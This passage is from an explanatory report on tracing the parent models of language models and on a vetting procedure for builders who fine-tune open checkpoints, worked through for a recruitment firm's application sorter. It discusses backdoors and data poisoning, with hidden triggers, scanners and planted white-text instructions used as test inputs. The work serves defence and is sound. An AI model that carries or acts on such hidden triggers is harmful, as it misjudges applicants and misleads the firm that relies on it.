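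The tool compares models layer by layer, so it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) presents a distance that works for models of different shapes. It describes each layer by how its weights relate the tokens shared by both models' vocabularies. This description is unaffected by rearrangements that leave a model's outputs unchanged, such as shuffled neurons. The distance is an angle, from 0 for equivalent weights to π/2 (about 1.571) for unrelated ones.

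| Relationship | Distance |
|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.020 |
| Parent and fine-tuned model | 0.141 |
| Merged model and one of its parents | 0.146 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.258 |
| Original and 3-bit copy | 0.528 |
| Parent and a copy with narrower layers | 1.056 |
| Parent and model after continued pretraining | 1.441 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.568 |

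Each figure for quantized copies comes from one model, and the other figures are medians. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the method detected 82 of 83 documented parent-child pairs. It detected 78 when the unrelated pairs included models from the same laboratory. The pair it missed in the easier test was Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. Meta made the 1B model by cutting down the 8B model and then training it to imitate a stronger model, a process called distillation.

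A model trained only on another model's answers shares no weights with it, so comparing their weights can't connect the two. It may still pick up some of the other model's weaknesses, as with the jailbreaks described earlier, so a large distance between two models' weights doesn't rule out a shared defect.

Ritch also checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two models that looked unrelated to their listed parents. In a few other cases, the listed parent was related to the model, but another model was a much closer match. Eight models whose listed parent was the assistant version of Qwen3-1.7B were almost identical to the base version, which has no assistant training. Ritch does not conclude that the labels are wrong. If they are, a builder who relied on one would test the wrong parent.

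Ritch's distance doesn't show which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer the order from the probabilities that models assign to fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the data raises these probabilities, and models later built on the fine-tuned model inherit the increase. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time when given the actual fine-tuning examples, which an outsider rarely has.

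### Comparing outputs

If a model is available only through an online service, outsiders can compare only its answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) did this with image classifiers in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*. For each candidate parent, they paired photographs with artificial images generated to produce nearly the same features in that parent. A classifier built on that parent should usually give both images in a pair the same label.

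With 100 pairs per candidate, the method identified the parents of all 126 classifiers that used frozen layers. Accuracy generally fell as more layers were fine-tuned. The method also wrongly named a parent for 5 of 36 classifiers that had none, and for 5 of 18 whose real parent wasn't among the candidates.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one language model was derived from another. The test gives both models random prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test reports a parent-child pair only if the suspected child agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the true pairs, and 90% to 95% of the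 pairs it reported were real.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, tried the same test on other models, and it found only 19% of related pairs at a 1% false alarm rate. Chat templates seem to explain much of the difference. The source models often received plain text while the suspect models received the same text inside a template, which changes the likely next token. When both received plain text, the test's AUC rose from 0.556 to 0.988.

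The paper's own method, also called Stemma, is less sensitive to wording because it uses multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 questions that the source model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way, then counts how often the suspect model picks the same wrong answers. In one example, the assistant version of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10. Across 770 pairs, the method found 87.8% of related models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones, with 1% false alarms. The test assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade it, and a match shows only that two models belong to the same family.

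Results like these can be worse on new models. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on how many tokens a service counts in each prompt. It worked perfectly during development but found only half of the related pairs it could assess in a new set.

Attackers can also use all of these methods. Chen and colleagues present their method both as a forensic tool and as a first step towards attacking a private model through its public parent. But a company that keeps its model's parent secret for this reason also prevents customers from checking the model for the parent's known defects.

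### The unnamed parent of Composer 2

Cursor was due to unveil its programming model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic* (2026). The launch post, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), attributed the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" but didn't name the model Cursor had started from. Some users found out without a provenance tool, by spotting a revealing model name in a web address the software used, according to a post in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

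On 20 March, the Chinese company Moonshot confirmed that its open model Kimi K2.5 was the foundation for Cursor's Composer 2. In the statement, which Willison (2026) quotes, Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

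Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), also from March, names Kimi K2.5 and gives reasons for choosing it, including its coding knowledge and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor has since been more open, stating on its page for the next version, Composer 2.5, that the model uses the same checkpoint.

The forum post also cited Kimi's licence, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". The partnership may have had different terms, so the missing name doesn't prove a breach.

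Because of the disclosure, Cursor's customers know to ask whether Composer 2 has a backdoor if someone finds one in Kimi K2.5. They can't assume that it does, because Cursor trained the model heavily. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes a Cursor employee as saying that about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must cover the model's capabilities and limits, its architecture and size, how to integrate it, and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could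 enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

Publishers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They still have to publish the summary. A builder who downloads an open checkpoint may therefore have a right to less information than one who pays for a closed model.

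Builders who modify a model can become providers too. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If builders can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original poses a systemic risk. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The Commission can revise these thresholds, so builders near them should check the current guidelines.

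The insurer is far below the thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights on 15 million tokens of letters takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the lower fallback threshold. Cursor is probably well over the threshold. If the employee's estimate refers to computing power, Cursor used about three times as much as the original training, or nine times the threshold.

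Even with full compliance, builders would know little about the training data. A public summary describes sources in broad terms, so it would not reveal the tiny amounts of poisoned text behind the pretraining backdoors described earlier. Cursor's technical report describes the data it added to Kimi K2.5 only as a "large code-dominated data mix", and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. A builder can ask a publisher whether the training data was poisoned, but if someone else tampered with the data, the publisher may not know.

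## A vetting procedure for downstream builders

A small team can check a downloaded model for most ordinary faults in two or three weeks. The team can't rule out a backdoor, so it also has to limit the damage a backdoor could do.

Suppose a recruitment firm with two engineers receives 20,000 job applications a year. It wants to adapt an open model with 7 billion weights to mark each application "interview" or "no interview". Recruiters will read the applications marked "interview", which should be about half of the total. The firm plans to train a low-rank adapter on past applications and run a 4-bit copy of the finished model on its own server.

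### What builders check now

Most builders do some testing, but few seem to look closely at a model before they adopt it. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build software on pretrained models. Fourteen described testing for failures, though for some this meant trying a few randomly chosen questions. Only five mentioned studying information about the model itself, and eight relied on the reputation of the company behind it. One said of choosing Meta, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side."

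In a separate survey of 86 practitioners, 96% said it was very or extremely important to check what was in the pretraining data, which publishers rarely release. They rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as the most serious problems.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked at developers' code instead. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, for example because loading them could run malicious code. Public GitHub code referred to 3,757 of them, and the common ways of loading them did not check where the model came from. People who use flagged models may be less careful than most, and checking a file by hand leaves no trace in the code.

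Official guidance recommends much more. The most detailed advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and seven partner agencies, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency. It covers trusted sources, safe file formats, a register of approved versions and monitoring. The agencies expanded it in March 2026, and their summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists performance testing among the main additions.

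The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is less far along. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only an annotated outline of its controls for fine-tuning predictive models, such as the firm's sorter. (A September 2026 order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

Builders also use *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, a list of risks and remedies from OWASP, a software security organisation. Neither this list nor the Australian guidance gives the number of cases a builder should test, so builders have to work that out themselves.

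### 1. Choose a parent and get it from its maker

The firm should pick a model whose maker describes the training data, the known limits and any tests for bias. It should download the model from the maker's own account and record the exact version, because an uploader can change the files later.

A stranger's model already tuned for recruitment would save work, but it is riskier. OWASP describes an attacker who fine-tunes a popular model to do well in one field and score highly on safety benchmarks, while hiding triggers in it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also warns about attackers who fine-tune existing models on poisoned data. Even a recruitment model built in good faith could cause problems if it was trained on biased hiring decisions.

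Choosing a checkpoint carefully takes about a day. It protects the firm from checkpoints published by impostors and from anything an intermediary has added, but not from defects in the developer's original checkpoint.

### 2. Verify the file and load it without running bundled code

The firm should first compare the file's hash or signature with the maker's, then check the file format. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone loads the file. The safetensors format stores the weights without code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that most models on Hugging Face still used unsafe formats, and it advises developers to load models in an isolated environment.

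The firm should open the file for the first time in a container that has no network connection, passwords or applicants' data, even if the loading software is described as safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in tools marketed as secure, including the "safe mode" of the Keras library. Each flaw let an attacker run code of their choice.

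The firm should also leave off trust_remote_code, a setting that allows Python code from a model's online repository to run. Nguyen and colleagues found developers switching it on in the same line of code that loaded a flagged model. Some models won't load without it, and the firm would then have to read their code or choose another parent model. Finally, an engineer should read the chat template, which is usually short, and look for instructions that don't belong there.

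These checks take a few hours. They can reveal malware, damaged downloads and altered templates, but nothing about behaviour stored in the weights.

### 3. Reproduce the published scores

Next, the firm runs two or three of the benchmarks that the maker reports, using the same settings. To save time, it could use 1,000 randomly chosen questions from a large benchmark. If the published score is 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, so a result between 67% and 73% would be consistent with the published one.

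A larger drop may have an ordinary cause, such as the wrong template or a differently worded prompt. If the engineers can't find such a cause, the firm should choose another model. Planting a backdoor sometimes damages a model's abilities, so an unexplained drop can be a sign of one, though a normal score doesn't rule one out.

This takes about a day. It also confirms that the firm has set the model up correctly, which makes later test results easier to interpret.

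### 4. Scan for hidden behaviour

The firm can run Microsoft's scanner on the parent before fine-tuning and again on the finished model. This might take a day or two with working code, and much longer if the engineers have to build the scanner from the published paper. A scan without an alarm proves little, and Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their own models.

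The second scan may be less informative. The scanner searches partly for text that makes the model assign an unusually high probability to its next word, and a model trained to answer only "interview" or "no interview" probably assigns a high probability to its answer most of the time.

The firm can also design its own test by considering who might attack it. The most likely attacker is an applicant who wants an interview, or someone who sells applicants a phrase that gets them one. An engineer could take 50 weak applications and add likely triggers, such as famous employers' names, strange strings of symbols or instructions in white text that a person wouldn't see. This would take an afternoon, but it would find only triggers the engineer thought of.

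### 5. Test for failures, bias and robustness before and after fine-tuning

Testing the model on its actual task takes the most work, perhaps a week, because recruiters have to prepare and judge the cases. The firm should run the same tests on the fine-tuned model and the parent, using a written prompt for the parent.

The recruiters first define a serious failure, such as marking for interview a nurse who has no nursing licence. They then check the model's decisions on 300 randomly chosen past applications that it did not train on. If they find no serious failures, the firm can be 95% confident, by the same calculation as for a scanner's false alarms, that the failure rate on similar applications is below about 1%, which could still mean 200 serious failures a year.

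The result doesn't show whether the model responds to a trigger. If one in a million ordinary applications contained the trigger, a random sample of 300 would have only a 0.03% chance of including it. But an attacker could put it in every application they sent.

Bias takes more cases to detect. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the model selects women less often than men, and would worry about a gap of 5 percentage points. If it compares separate applications from men and women, the number it needs in each group is

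n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With rates of 50% and 45%, n is about 1,560, so the firm would need 3,120 applications in total. A 10-point gap would need only about 384 per group.

The firm can manage with fewer by testing each application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Two real applicants differ in experience, education and much else, and those differences make it hard to see a small effect of gender. In a matched pair everything except the name is the same, so only the pairs with different decisions provide evidence of a gap. The number of pairs needed is

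n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − g²) / g²

where D is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, and g is the gap. Suppose the model selects only the man's version in 7.5% of pairs and only the woman's in 2.5%. D is then 10% and g is 5%, and the firm needs 306 pairs.

| Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed to detect a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| 6% | 180 |
| 10% | 306 |
| 20% | 619 |
| 50% | 1,560 |

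Pairing brings no benefit in the last row because the two decisions in a pair are no more alike than decisions on unrelated applications. A model that changed half its decisions when only the name changed would have a serious problem anyway.

With pairs, the firm also doesn't need to know the sex of real applicants. But a model can infer gender from details other than the name, such as membership of a women's football team, so the recruiters should vary some of those too. The firm should test its main occupations separately, because a preference for men in engineering and for women in nursing could cancel out in the total.

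Each additional comparison increases the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons, an unbiased model would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one. Lowering the false alarm rate for each comparison to 0.5% would reduce that chance to about 5%, but the firm would then need about 520 pairs per comparison instead of 306.

A test that finds no significant gap doesn't show that there is none. If the firm tested 306 pairs and the decisions differed within 10% of them, but the differences balanced out, the true gap could still be about 3.5 points in either direction.

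To test robustness, the recruiters can reorder or reword applications without changing the facts and count how often the decision changes. This measures sensitivity to ordinary variation, but an applicant who guessed the firm's parent model could also search for wording that fools it. Testing for that takes skills that many small teams lack.

If a gap is small in the parent and clearly larger after fine-tuning, the firm's past hiring decisions are the likely source, although a parent can also pass on a bias it didn't show before. Either way, the firm should correct its training data and test again. It shouldn't rely on fine-tuning to remove inherited defects. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that pruning, compression or fine-tuning can reduce some poisoning, but some backdoors in earlier experiments still worked every time after ordinary fine-tuning.

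### 6. Repeat the tests on the file to be deployed

Quantizing the model to about 4.5 bits per weight would shrink it from 14 gigabytes to about 4. The firm should do the conversion itself, then repeat its tests on the resulting file in the software it will use at work. This fits the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to verify and test each new version before approving it.

The firm can run the original and the quantized copy on the same applications, so it can use the formula for pairs again. If the two disagree on 10% of applications, 306 applications are enough to detect a 5-point change in the selection rate. The firm should also repeat the name test, because the overall selection rate could stay the same while the gap between men and women grew.

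With the test cases already written, this takes about a day. It can reveal damage from rounding, a faulty template and attacks that appear only after quantization, but it is no better than the earlier tests at finding a secret trigger. The firm should record the hash of the file that passed, deploy exactly that file, and rerun a shorter set of tests whenever it updates the software.

### 7. Limit access, log decisions and prepare for a recall

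Any backdoor that remains can do only what the system around the model allows. The sorter needs only to read one application and return one of two labels, so it can run without access to the internet, email or other applicants' files, and the software can discard any other answer. These limits would leave a backdoor meant to steal passwords with no way to send them, but they wouldn't stop one that gets the wrong person an interview.

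Recruiters will read the applications marked "interview", so mistakes among the rejections are easier to miss. The firm could have a recruiter review 50 randomly chosen rejections a week without seeing the model's decision. After six weeks, it would have another 300 cases, this time from current applicants. Testing once before launch can't replace these reviews, because applications and software change. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof, based on Kurt Gödel's logic, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

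For each decision, the firm should log the application's number, the time, the answer and the hash of the model file. It should also record the parent and its version, the adapter, the training data, the chat template, the conversion software and the test results. If someone later reports a backdoor in the parent, the firm can quickly check whether its model is affected. If the trigger is known, the firm can search past applications for it and reconsider its decisions on any that contain it.

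A recall also requires a fallback, such as an earlier approved model or enough recruiters to sort applications by hand. Setting all this up might take three or four days, and the weekly review a few hours. The logs and stored applications contain personal information, so the firm has to protect them and decide when to delete them.

### What different builders can manage

A lone developer can choose a parent checkpoint carefully, load it safely and reproduce a score in two or three days. A short script can swap the names in several hundred job applications. But judging serious failures takes knowledge of recruitment, and reviewing rejections takes time every week. A developer who can't arrange both should probably choose a task in which mistakes matter less.

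A company can carry out the whole procedure, pay outside testers to attack the system, and perhaps negotiate with its suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put security requirements and shared responsibilities into contracts, and to make sure suppliers report incidents. This advice helps a company that buys a model or service, but someone who downloads a free checkpoint usually has only a licence.

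A government laboratory can do work that no single builder would pay for. NIST's projects include the TrojAI challenge, which tests how well detectors find planted backdoors (NIST, 2026). NIST is also drafting a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). A government laboratory could also test the most popular parent models once and publish the results, which would save thousands of builders from repeating the same work. With a maker's consent, it might inspect training data that the maker would never show a small firm.

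### Who should be responsible

One view is that the makers of parent models should do most of the checking. Only they have the training data, so only they can search it for poisoned documents or measure how it represents different groups. They can also fix a defect once for everyone, and they usually have more specialists than the people who use their models. Digregorio and colleagues write that model-sharing sites and software often shift responsibility for security to users, but their survey found that users tend to trust settings labelled as secure.

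The case for making builders responsible is that only they know how they use the model. The maker of a general 7-billion-parameter model doesn't know that a recruitment firm will train it on past hiring decisions, compress its weights to 4 bits and use it to screen job applications from nurses. The maker can't test that system and didn't choose the hiring decisions that may have made it biased. The builder also decides what the model may access and whether a person reviews its answers.

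Official bodies haven't settled what model developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists these responsibilities among the matters that still need clarifying.

It seems reasonable to give each party the checks that only it can do. Makers would examine their data, publish hashes and test results, and warn users about defects. Builders would test the finished system and control what it can do. But a maker who gives a model away may not know who uses it, and a small builder may not have the staff to run its tests. Makers and builders would also depend on each other after a failure. If a researcher reported a trigger in the firm's parent model, the maker could search its training data to find out how the trigger got there, and the firm could search its records for applicants who had used the trigger.
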